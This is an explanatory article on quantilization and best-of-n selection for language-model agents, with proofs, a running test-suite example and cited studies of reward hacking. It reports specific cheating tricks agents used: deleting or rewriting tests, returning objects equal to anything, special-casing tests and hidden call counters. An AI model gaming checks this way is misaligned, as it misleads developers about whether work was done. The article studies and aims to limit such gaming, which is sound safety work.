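# Quantilization and best-of-n selection for the actions of language-model agents

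## How an agent chooses among sampled actions

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly prompting a language model for the next action. The model writes a command or an edit, ordinary software executes it, and the result goes back to the model. Because a language model produces its output by random sampling, the same situation can yield a sensible action on one draw and a harmful one on the next. Developers use this variety by sampling several proposed actions and adding a step that picks one.

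In the usual method, best-of-n sampling, the agent draws n proposed actions, scores them all and takes the one with the highest score. In quantilization, an idea from AI safety research, the agent instead chooses at random among the better-scoring proposals. Scores are often wrong, and the random choice means that an action with a mistakenly high score is not automatically chosen.

### One turn of the loop

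At the start of each turn, the harness, which is the software around the model, supplies the task, the actions so far and their outputs as context. In a plain agent, the model then writes a single action, and the harness executes it and returns the result. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) added a selection step before execution for agents that work in a computer terminal. At each turn, the model generated up to eight candidate actions from the same history. A selector, itself a language model, read the task, the history and the candidates, but not the reasoning that the model had written before each candidate, and chose one. The harness executed that action, added the action and its output to the history, and discarded the other candidates.

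Let *h* be the history at some turn and π(*a* | *h*) the probability that the model proposes action *a* given that history. Each candidate is a separate draw from this distribution, called the base policy, which describes how the agent would behave if nothing selected among its proposals. The base policy depends on both the model and its context, so rewording the instructions changes it even if the model stays the same.

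A candidate can also be a whole run, the full sequence of actions and observations on one task. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) compares selection among single actions with selection among whole runs, using three candidates for each. In the first case, the selector chose one of three proposed actions at every turn. In the second, the agent attempted the task three times from the beginning, and the selector then compared the final answers, the submitted code changes or, where neither was available, the complete records of the runs. The arithmetic of selection is the same in both cases, but a selector judging a single action has to predict what the action will do, whereas one judging a finished run can inspect the results.

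Selection at run time changes only which of the model's proposed actions is carried out, not the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Training the model against the same score does change the weights, so every later candidate is sampled from a different base policy.

### Proxy score, true value and gaming

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a function, and the bug makes one of the project's tests fail. The agent can remove the failure by correcting the function or by deleting the test. A selector that counts passing tests gives both actions full marks, although the developer wanted only the first. Coding assistants do delete tests in practice. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when the tests failed.

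The number of passing tests is a proxy score, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. An action's true value is how well it serves the designer's intention. Gaming means scoring well on the proxy in ways that don't serve that intention. In most of the literature, the term for this is "reward hacking", which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

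Researchers cannot measure true value directly, so they approximate it with a second check that the agent cannot optimize for. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents develop software against visible tests of individual features, and the benchmark then runs the code on held-out tests that combine those features as a real user would. The difference between the two results estimates how much the agents gamed the visible tests. Some agents stored the visible tests' answers in a lookup table instead of implementing the features.

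Zhong and colleagues altered tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. In one task, the correct count was 2 but the altered test required 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, so the agents could pass only by cheating. They edited the tests, returned objects that compare as equal to anything, or wrote code that recognised the particular test and returned the answer needed to pass. Some kept a hidden count of calls so they could return different results for the same input.

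Restricting access to the test files helps prevent cheating. When the experimenters hid the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks fell too. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and blocked edits, but agents could still use the other tricks. So a selector that relies on tests is usually still open to some exploit, even if its designer has closed the most obvious one.

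### A running example

An agent must make a project's failing tests pass. The suite has ten tests, one of which is faulty, so a correct repair passes nine. The harness applies each candidate change to a fresh copy of the project and runs the suite there. The proxy score is the number of tests that pass.

The base policy contains three kinds of action. Half of the proposals fix the code. Another 48% are honest patches that do not work and pass only six tests. The remaining 2% alter the check: they rewrite the tests so that all ten pass, and leave the bug where it was. Let a real fix have a true value of 1 and everything else 0. (An altered check arguably deserves a negative value, since it also hides the bug. Zero keeps the sums simple and, if anything, flatters the gaming.)

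The 2% is invented, but it falls within the range measured for current agents. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In November 2026, the share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These are shares of whole runs, so they apply most directly when each candidate is a run.

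A model's rate of cheating varies too much between tasks for one figure to describe it, though. Roth and colleagues ran four 2026 models on two older benchmarks. The models cheated at most 2% of the time on *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of coding problems that agents can game, but 78 to 100% of the time on the impossible tasks of Zhong and colleagues. The evaluation group METR had already reported a similar spread in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 gamed 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, and every run of one task from another set.

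Small changes of context can greatly change how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that only a forbidden cheat could pass. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. After Vaid added a sentence stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) did. A designer who measures a 2% cheating rate in one setting therefore knows little about the rate in others.

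### Measuring what selection does

If the harness now draws four candidates and takes the one with the highest proxy score, it picks the altered check whenever that appears among the four, which happens 7.8% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴). It picks a patch that does not work only if all four candidates are of that kind, which happens 5.3% of the time (0.48⁴). It picks a real fix the other 86.9% of the time.

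| Action | Base policy | Tests passed | True value | After best of four | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the code | 50% | 9 | 1 | 86.9% | 1.74 |
| Patch that does not work | 48% | 6 | 0 | 5.3% | 0.11 |
| Alters the check | 2% | 10 | 0 | 7.8% | 3.88 |

The last column gives the probability ratio *q*(*a*)/*p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is an action's probability under the base policy and *q*(*a*) is its probability after selection. A ratio of 1 means that selection has not changed the action's probability. Here selection has made the altered check almost four times as likely. A selector that always found the top-scoring action would raise the altered check's probability from 2% to 100%, a ratio of 50, which is the maximum for this action because no probability can exceed 1.

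To describe the whole shift in one number, researchers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). It is the average logarithm of the probability ratio, where the average weights each action by its probability after selection:

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*a*) · ln[*q*(*a*)/*p*(*a*)]

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. In the example, the fixes contribute 0.869 × ln 1.74 = 0.481, the patches that do not work contribute −0.117, and the altered check contributes 0.105, for a total of 0.47 nats. The divergence would be 0 if selection changed nothing, and ln 50, about 3.91, if it produced the altered check every time.

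The difference between the two measures matters most for rare disasters. If selection raises the probability of a disastrous action from one in a million to one in a thousand, the new risk may be intolerable, yet the action adds less than 0.01 nats to the divergence because its weight in the average is so small. A loose limit on the average would therefore allow this increase, while limiting every ratio to less than 1,000 would prevent it.

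The divergence also doesn't show whether a shift in the distribution is good or bad. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, one of which the score wrongly rates at 1. Shifting probability away from the overrated output produces a divergence of 0.28 nats and cuts the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15. A much smaller shift towards it, of 0.013 nats, raises the overestimate to 0.40. A small divergence does, however, limit how much selection can change the average error. Wahi shows that if the score's error always lies within an interval of width *M*, the change is at most *M* times the square root of half the divergence.

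### Why harder selection can help or hurt

A careful reviewer could replace the test count, ranking real fixes first and altered checks last. With four candidates, the agent would then submit a real fix if at least one of them is a real fix, which happens 93.75% of the time. It would submit an altered check only if all four candidates are altered checks, about once in six million tries. With sixteen candidates, the success rate passes 99.99%. More candidates can only help here, because the reviewer ranks the action the designer wants highest.

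When the agent selects the patch that passes the most tests, choosing among sixteen candidates gives worse results than choosing among four. The share of real fixes falls from 86.9% to 72.4%, and the share of patches that alter the checks rises from 7.8% to 27.6%. The early gain came from removing patches that do not work, which both scores do well. With sixteen candidates, hardly any such patches are left to remove, and stronger selection mostly replaces real fixes with patches that alter the checks. The average number of passing tests keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady improvement.

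Experiments with agents support the claim that selection can help. Kang and colleagues used the same small model to propose actions throughout and changed only the selector. The agent solved 50.0% of its tasks without selection, 51.0% when the small model chose among eight candidates, and 68.0% when a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose among eight. The proposals included good actions, but the weaker selector mostly failed to recognise them. Its errors look like noise rather than a systematic preference for bad actions, which would explain why the extra candidates barely helped but did no visible damage.

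Systematic errors in the score are the dangerous kind. Wahi computed best-of-n exactly for five possible outputs, where the highest-scoring output had a base probability of 0.5% and a true value of only 0.10. As the number of candidates grew, average true value first rose from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then fell towards 0.10. With a second score, which overrated an output that was already common, average true value fell from the start. But even a large error is harmless if it raises every output's score by the same amount, because selection depends only on the ranking.

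A designer rarely knows which of these situations the agent is in. In the running example, taking a single proposal at random solves half the tasks. Choosing among four candidates solves most of the rest, but with nearly four times as much gaming. The quantilizer is the best-known attempt to keep most of that gain with little of the gaming by selecting less hard. It caps the probability ratio of every action. This approach depends on the proposals being mostly harmless to begin with, which is harder to assume when a model has reasoned, tried things out and revised before submitting any candidates to the selector.

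## Quantilization and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer in 2015 and presented it the next year at AAAI's workshop on *AI, Ethics, and Society*. Taylor was concerned about agents that maximize an incomplete goal, such as a trading program designed to make money without regard for whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer pursues the same goal, but only as far as a distribution of ordinary, trusted actions allows.

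### The rule

A *q*-quantilizer needs a proxy score, a trusted distribution *p* over actions, and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, gives the example of a distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them. For a language-model agent, the natural candidate for *p* is the base policy, though it may not be trustworthy.

The rule ranks all actions by proxy score. Starting from the top, it adds up their probabilities under *p* until the total reaches *q*, and it discards everything further down. It then picks at random from what is left, keeping the relative likelihoods the actions had under *p*. If *Q*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* after quantilizing, then:

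- *Q*(*a*) = *p*(*a*)/*q* for every action above the cutoff;
- *Q*(*a*) = 0 for every action below it;
- the action at the cutoff, where the running total reaches *q*, receives whatever probability remains.

A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring tenth of the trusted distribution *p*. With *q* = 1, the agent imitates *p*. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that always takes the highest-scoring action *p* can produce.

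A program rarely knows the probability of every possible action, but it can approximate quantilization by sampling. For example, it could draw 1,000 candidates from *p*, score them, and execute one of the top 100 at random.

### Why the cost stays limited

Suppose each action *a* has a cost *c*(*a*), zero or positive, that the proxy score doesn't measure. The designer doesn't know the cost of any particular action, only that the average cost under the trusted distribution is at most *k*. Taylor's guarantee is that the average cost under a *q*-quantilizer is then at most *k*/*q*. The proof has three steps.

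1. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times likelier. Above the cutoff the ratio *Q*(*a*)/*p*(*a*) is exactly 1/*q*, and below it the ratio is 0. The cutoff action and those above it together have a probability of at least *q* under *p*, so the share left over for the cutoff action is at most *p*(*a*)/*q*.
2. Because *c*(*a*) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality: *Q*(*a*)·*c*(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)·*c*(*a*)/*q*.
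3. Adding this up over all actions gives Σ *Q*(*a*)·*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *p*(*a*)·*c*(*a*) ≤ *k*/*q*.

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from sampling the trusted distribution, and the expected harm from a 0.01-quantilizer is at most a hundred times. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The person picking is very likely safe without inspecting any of them.

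The cap also limits the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio. Because no ratio exceeds 1/*q*, the divergence can't exceed ln(1/*q*), which is 2.3 nats for *q* = 0.1.

### The running example at different values of *q*

In the example of the failing test suite, the base policy alters the check 2% of the time. If altering the check has a hidden cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0, then *k* = 0.02.

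At *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer samples from the top-scoring 10% of the base distribution. The altered check, with ten passes, makes up 2 of those 10 percentage points, and real fixes, with nine passes, make up the other 8. The agent therefore alters the check 20% of the time and fixes the code 80% of the time. At *q* = 0.02, the altered check makes up the entire top 2%, so the agent alters the check every time.

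| *q* | Alters the check | Fixes the code | Patch that does not work | Average tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 48% | 7.6 |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 62.5% | 35% | 8.0 |
| 0.52 | 3.8% | 96.2% | 0% | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 92% | 0% | 9.1 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 9.2 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.0 |

The gaming rate equals the theorem's upper bound of 0.02/*q* in every row because the gamed action has the top score. The best setting is *q* = 0.52, which includes all the real fixes and none of the patches that do not work. It produces a real fix 96.2% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the best of four candidates. As with best-of-n, the average number of tests passed keeps rising past the best setting, here as *q* falls below 0.52, so a designer who chose *q* to maximize that average would make it much too small.

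*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a milder example of the same problem. Two ordinary outputs each have a probability of 49%. One has a true value of 0.9 and a proxy score of 0.62, and the other has a true value of 0.6 and a proxy score of 0.48. A third output, the "hack", has a probability of 2% and a true value of only 0.4, but its proxy score of 0.64 is slightly the highest. Before selection, the score still correlates positively with true value, and a designer who checked it on typical cases would find it informative.

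Sampling without selection gives an average true value of 0.74 in this example, and a maximizer gets 0.4. A 0.1-quantilizer produces the hack 20% of the time and the best output 80% of the time, for an average of 0.80. Even this fairly aggressive quantilizer improves on no selection, because the hack is poor but not disastrous. The cap on probabilities is the same in both examples, but the harm done at a given *q* depends on how bad the rare actions are.

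### Why no other rule can promise more

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on cost achieves a higher average proxy score than quantilizing. The easiest way to see why is to imagine an opponent who studies the agent's rule and then places the hidden costs anywhere, as long as the average cost under *p* does not exceed *k*.

The opponent's best move is to put all the cost on the action whose probability the rule has multiplied most. If that action has probability *p*(*a*) under the trusted distribution, the opponent can give it a cost of *k*/*p*(*a*). The agent's expected cost is then *k* times the action's probability ratio. A rule's worst-case expected cost is therefore *k* times its largest ratio, so keeping it to at most *k*/*q* requires every ratio to be at most 1/*q*.

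We get the highest average score under that cap by giving the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap permits, then doing the same for the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting distribution is the *q*-quantilizer.

A maximizer does very badly against this opponent. If *k* is 0.02 and the maximizer picks an action that the trusted distribution produces once in a million draws, the opponent can give that action a cost of 20,000. If the trusted distribution never produces the action, the cost has no limit. Ryan Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that many methods that mix optimization with imitation have the same weakness. For example, an agent might add a bonus to the score for resembling the demonstrations, then take the single action with the highest total. When actions are continuous,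 any single action has zero probability under the demonstrations, so nothing limits its hidden cost.

The opponent is a very pessimistic model of the world. The theorem shows that quantilizing is the best response when the designer knows nothing about which actions carry the cost, but designers usually know something. In the running example, a harness that rejected every patch touching the test files would remove all the gaming and make quantilizing unnecessary. In practice, agents have other exploits, as Zhong and colleagues found when they made the tests read-only, and quantilization is meant for the ones the designer hasn't thought of.

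### When the score also misses benefits

Taylor's proof assumes that the hidden cost is never negative, but scores can also underrate good actions, which makes the hidden cost negative. Carey extended the theory to cover this case with what he called the "robust reward problem". It consists of a set of actions, an explicit reward *U* (the proxy score), a set of possible implicit rewards *I* (whatever the score leaves out) and a distribution *D* of human demonstrations. An action's true value is *U* + *I*. The agent knows only that the average of *I* over the demonstrations is at least −*k*. This reflects the idea that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must show it in the demonstrations. The strategy with the best guarantee depends on how large or small the implicit reward can be.

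If the implicit reward has an upper limit *c* but no lower limit, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. The average true value is at least

E[*U*] − *k*/*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*,

where E[*U*] is the quantilizer's average proxy score. With *c* = 0 this is Taylor's result. The last term can be large. Take *q* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.02. If there are no hidden benefits, the hidden loss is at most 0.2. If an action can have a hidden benefit of up to 1, the hidden loss can reach 9.2. The reason is that nine tenths of the demonstrations might each carry a hidden benefit of 1 while the remaining tenth carry a loss of 9.2. The average comes to −0.02, which satisfies the assumption, and the quantilizer might select precisely the harmful tenth. MIRI lists this among the method's weaknesses: quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. (Another weakness on the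 list is repeated decisions, where the permitted increase in risk applies again at each one.)

Suppose instead that the implicit reward is never below −*c* but has no upper limit. A maximizer is then guaranteed the highest available proxy score minus *c*, and an imitator is guaranteed the demonstrations' average score minus *k*. Carey shows that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of these two. A quantilizer discards part of the demonstrations, and all the hidden benefits could lie in that part, so it could lose the full *c* on everything it keeps. Since it faces that loss anyway, it might as well take the top-scoring action.

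If losses and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Every other strategy makes some action more common than in the demonstrations and another less common. An opponent can assign an enormous loss to the first action and an offsetting benefit to the second, so that the demonstrations still look adequate on average while the agent's expected result is as bad as the opponent likes.

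A coding agent probably comes closest to the case where quantilizing is best, because a patch can be only somewhat better than its test results suggest, but a destructive command can do far more harm than any test measures. The guarantee can still be too cautious to act on. In the running example, dividing the number of tests passed by ten puts the proxy score on the same scale as the true value. A real fix then has a proxy score of 0.9 and a true value of 1, so its implicit reward is +0.1. The implicit reward is −1 for the altered check and −0.6 for the patch that does not work, and its average over the base policy is −0.258.

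With these figures, Carey's formula guarantees an average true value of 0.5 at *q* = 1 and only 0.32 at *q* = 0.52. A designer who chose *q* by the guarantee alone would set it to 1, which means no selection, and would give up a success rate of 96%. The guarantee must hold even if the best-scoring half of the proposals contains nearly all the hidden losses, but in this example most of the loss lies in the patches that score worst. So a designer who quantilizes here is also assuming that the score is mostly right about the bulk of the actions, which the theorem doesn't require or establish.

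### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three computer-control tasks in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted.

- In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finishing point from the dip between two hills. The true aim was to finish quickly, but the agent's score was how far to the right the car was at each step. There were 901 demonstrations, which the experimenter produced by playing the game.
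- In Hopper, a simulated figure moves forward by hopping. The true score counted distance and time, while the agent's score was the average forward lean at the ankle. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
- In Video Pinball, the agent's score was the ordinary game score. The true score subtracted a penalty for the time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, where it can collect points indefinitely. The 380 demonstrations came from an existing collection of human games.

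To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the flawed score, kept the top fraction *q* and trained a neural network to copy them. Carey reported results for *q* = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each, although the paper's description of its methods gives a narrower range, 0.125 to 0.5. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that copied all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the flawed score.

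The maximizers gamed all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers achieved higher true scores than the maximizers on all three.

The quantilizers did much less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger fractions barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is more favourable than these results.

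The results don't match the theory either. Quantilizing has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three tasks in which the implicit reward has an upper limit, yet the method did better in Hopper. This is probably because leaning forward went together with moving well in Hopper's human demonstrations, so the top demonstrations by the flawed score were also better by the true one. In Video Pinball, a smaller *q* didn't even produce a consistently higher game score. The training set may have been too small, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games, too few for a network to learn from. Carey names two general sources of this kind of error: the agent has only a sample from the trusted distribution, and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer.

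The experiments are weak evidence about whether an approximate quantilizer is useful, and they don't test the theorem, which holds whatever happens in a simulator. They confirm that staying close to human behaviour prevents the gaming that maximization leads to, but imitation prevents it too. Selecting among the demonstrations gave an extra benefit in one task out of three, at one setting. The trusted distribution was also close to ideal, since it came from people playing a game more or less as intended. Results from small networks that copy human players provide little evidence about language models that write their own proposals.

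### Choosing the fraction

In a June 2017 post, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described how a quantilizer can fail. Quantilization suits situations where many actions score well and have little hidden cost, while a thin tail of actions scores even better but has an enormous cost. If *q* is too large, the agent lets in too many mediocre actions, as in the running example at *q* = 0.8, where more than a third of the chosen patches do not work. If *q* is too small, the agent chooses only from the costly tail, as at *q* = 0.02. If every high-scoring action is costly, no value of *q* helps, because the score itself is bad.

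Armstrong also considered a different rule, which picks at random among the actions whose score is within some percentage of the maximum. This rule is less likely to admit mediocre actions but more likely to leave only harmful ones to pick from. In the running example, a 10% margin would admit patches that pass nine or ten tests, and the chosen patch would alter the check 3.8% of the time. With a 5% margin, the chosen patch would alter the check every time.

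Armstrong also suggested arranging the task so that safe actions can reach nearly the highest score. For example, an agent's goal might be to make a single paperclip, with no credit for more and the necessary tools within reach. A designer could similarly treat nine passes on the test suite as full marks. Real fixes and altered checks would then tie, and picking at random among them would select an altered check only 3.8% of the time. Both versions require someone to judge correctly beforehand what a safe success looks like.

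*Embedded Agency* gives a formula for choosing the fraction. If the designer can tolerate an average hidden cost of *r*, then *q* should be *k*/*r*. If *k* is a 2% gaming rate and *r* is 10%, *q* is 0.2. This works only if the estimate of *k* is right. If the agent's actual rate is 8%, the same *q* permits gaming up to 40% of the time. Vaid's experiment, in which one added sentence raised cheating from 7% to 44%, shows how far off an estimate can be. At a base rate of 44%, the bound for a 0.2-quantilizer is above 100%, so it places no effective limit on gaming.

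Watching the results as *q* falls doesn't solve the problem either. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering *q* can seem to improve performance while the risk builds up, until the agent fails, possibly all at once. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues more generally that designers can't tell where optimizing a proxy turns harmful until they get there. They would need to know how large the score's errors are among extreme actions, which they could know only if they could already write down the true goal. The paper concludes that optimization needs a limit set on principle. This is a good argument for a cap, but it also undermines any claim to know where to set it.

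### Delegating to a maximizer

Before quantilizers, the usual proposal for a less ambitious agent was a satisficer, which accepts any action whose expected score passes some threshold. Critics objected that a satisficer might build a maximizer to act in its place. A maximizer is very likely to pass the threshold, so building one is an acceptable action, and the threshold no longer keeps the agent safe. Armstrong made a version of this argument in 2011 about satisficers that can modify themselves.

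Taylor replies that a quantilizer can avoid the problem, because maximizing is a good way to pass a threshold but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times as likely to delegate as an agent sampling from the trusted distribution, however high delegating scores. If people in the agent's position would build and launch a maximizer once in a million times, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in ten thousand. MIRI attributes this protection to such a step being "bizarre" under the trusted distribution.

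*Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. This is compatible with Taylor's argument, which limits how often the agent takes a rare step but offers no protection when the step is common. Suppose 5% of the ordinary actions in some job consist of starting an automated search for the highest-scoring solution. A 0.05-quantilizer could then start such a search every time without exceeding its cap, and nothing in the rule would make the search mild.

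## Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-n has no cutoff or fraction *q* to set, but its guarantee is very similar to Taylor's. Choosing among ten candidates can make an action at most ten times as likely as it is under the base policy, which is also the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer. Developers who use best-of-n with few candidates therefore already have much of a quantilizer's protection, if the base policy is trustworthy. Most of the literature on best-of-n measures its strength by KL divergence rather than by this limit, and which rule is milder can depend on the measure used.

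### Why no action becomes more than *n* times likelier

A selector can only return one of the *n* candidates in front of it. An action's probability after selection, *Q*(*a*), therefore can't exceed the probability that the action appears among the candidates at all. If a single draw produces the action with probability *p*(*a*), then *n* independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − *p*(*a*))ⁿ, so

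*Q*(*a*) ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*(*a*))ⁿ ≤ *n*·*p*(*a*).

The second step holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Dividing by *p*(*a*) shows that the probability ratio is at most *n*.

The limit is the same whether the score comes from a test suite, a reward model or a language model that is trying to sabotage the task. Taylor's argument that a cap on the ratio also caps harm still applies. If the average hidden harm under the base policy is at most *k*, then under best-of-n it is at most *n*·*k*.

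Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derived the exact ratio for best-of-n. Let *F* be the probability that a fresh draw scores no higher than the action, and let *r* be the share of those draws that score strictly lower. The ratio is then

*F*ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹).

The first factor is at most 1, and it shrinks quickly for actions that other draws easily beat. The second lies between 1 and *n*. In the running example with four candidates, the altered check has *F* = 1 and *r* = 0.98, so its ratio is 1 + 0.98 + 0.96 + 0.94 = 3.88. The patch that does not work has *F* = 0.48 and *r* = 0, so its ratio is 0.48³ = 0.11. The ratio gets close to *n* only for an action that is both rare and near the top of the ranking, as an unnoticed exploit is likely to be.

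Repeated selection multiplies the limit. Sessa and colleagues note that taking the best of *n* outputs, each already the best of *n*, amounts to best-of-*n*². A harness that picks the best candidate from each of ten groups of ten, then picks the best of those ten, has a limit of 100.

Filtering the candidates first doesn't lower the limit. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied systems in which a safety model rejects some candidates and a reward model ranks the rest. They constructed a case where an unsafe output of probability ε passes the filter and gets the top reward score. The system then selects it from N candidates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, which equals the limit above. If ε is 1%, this probability is 63% with 100 candidates and 99% with 500. The average errors of both models shrink towards zero as ε does,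 so a designer who tested them on typical outputs would find them almost perfect.

### Picking at random from the top few

When a program approximates a quantilizer by drawing *m* candidates and picking one of the *k* best at random, the probability ratio *Q*(*a*)/*p*(*a*) is at most *m*/*k*. An action *a* appears *m*·*p*(*a*) times on average among the *m* draws, and the program picks each copy with probability at most 1/*k*, so *Q*(*a*) is at most *m*·*p*(*a*)/*k*. Best-of-n is the case *k* = 1.

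The best of 10, a random pick from the top 2 of 20 and a random pick from the top 10 of 100 all have a limit of 10. In the running example, they alter the check 18.3%, 19.6% and 20.0% of the time, respectively. The exact 0.1-quantilizer also alters it 20.0% of the time. The extra draws raise the average score but don't reduce gaming. The mean percentile of the chosen candidate, ranked against the base policy, rises from 90.9% for the best of 10 to 94.6% for the top 10 of 100. When each candidate is a whole run, that small gain requires ten times as many runs.

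Ordinary software has to make the random pick, because if the selector chooses among the *k* finalists itself, a bad selector can always choose the worst one, and the limit goes back up to *m*.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, arrived at the same rule without citing Taylor. They maximized the average proxy score minus a penalty on any probability above *M* times the base policy's. The solution is to sample from the top 1/*M* of the base policy, which is a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*M*. Their practical version draws *N* candidates and picks at random from the top *N*/*M*, rounded up. The strength of selection is then set by *M* instead of the number of draws. With *M* fixed at 10, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only locates the cutoff more precisely and leaves the limit on the ratio of selected to base probability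 at 10, whereas in best-of-n it raises that limit from 10 to 1,000.

A harness can also quantilize without drawing a large batch. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) analysed "rewind-and-repeat", which draws one candidate at a time and stops at the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a fraction *q* of the base policy's candidates reach the threshold, the result is a *q*-quantilizer that takes 1/*q* draws on average. With *q* = 0.1, it takes ten draws on average and selects candidates with a mean percentile of 95, compared with 90.9 for the best of ten.

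The outcome depends heavily on the threshold. In the running example, a threshold of nine passing tests gives the best setting, *q* = 0.52, and takes about two draws on average. A threshold of ten, which a developer sets by telling an agent to retry until all the tests pass, gives *q* = 0.02, so the harness draws 50 candidates on average and submits an altered check every time.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

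Papers on best-of-n commonly give its KL divergence from the base policy as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The derivation assumes that no two actions have the same score and that each action has a negligible probability. It replaces each action's score with its percentile *u*, the probability that an action drawn from the base policy scores lower, and then proceeds in three steps.

1. The percentile of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of *n* draws falls below *u* only if all of them do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the highest, *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹.
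2. The base policy's density is 1 everywhere, so *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹ is also the probability ratio at percentile *u*. For the best of ten, the ratio is 10 at the very top, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median.
3. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio after selection, which is ln *n* + (*n* − 1) times the average of ln *u*. Integrating *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹·ln *u* from 0 to 1 gives −1/*n* for that average, so the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

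| Candidates | Largest possible ratio | KL by the formula (nats) | KL in the running example (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.62 | 3.09 |

The last column is lower because the running example has only three kinds of action. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as an equality, is only an upper bound when outputs are discrete. An output with substantial probability covers an interval of percentiles, and its ratio is the average of *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹ over that interval. Averaging evens out the ratios, which can only lower the divergence.

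Their simplest example is a fair coin, with heads scored higher than tails. As *n* grows, best-of-n produces heads almost every time, and the divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula already gives 1.40 nats for ten tosses and grows without limit.

The gap is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1) times the probability that two draws from the base policy coincide, so it is small when repeats are unlikely. With ten candidates and a one-in-a-million chance of a match, the formula is off by less than 0.0002 nats. Long answers rarely repeat, so the formula is accurate for most of them. It fails when the top-scoring output is common enough to appear several times among the candidates. When Beirami and colleagues tried the prompt "What is the capital of France?" on Google's Gemma model, the formula's estimate was already far too high at around 20 candidates.

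Coarse scores have the same effect even when every text is unique. Thousands of different patches, each with a tiny probability, might pass nine tests. If the harness chooses at random among tied patches, it raises all their probabilities by the same factor, and the divergence is the same as if they were one action. The divergence in the running example therefore stays at 0.80 nats for ten candidates.

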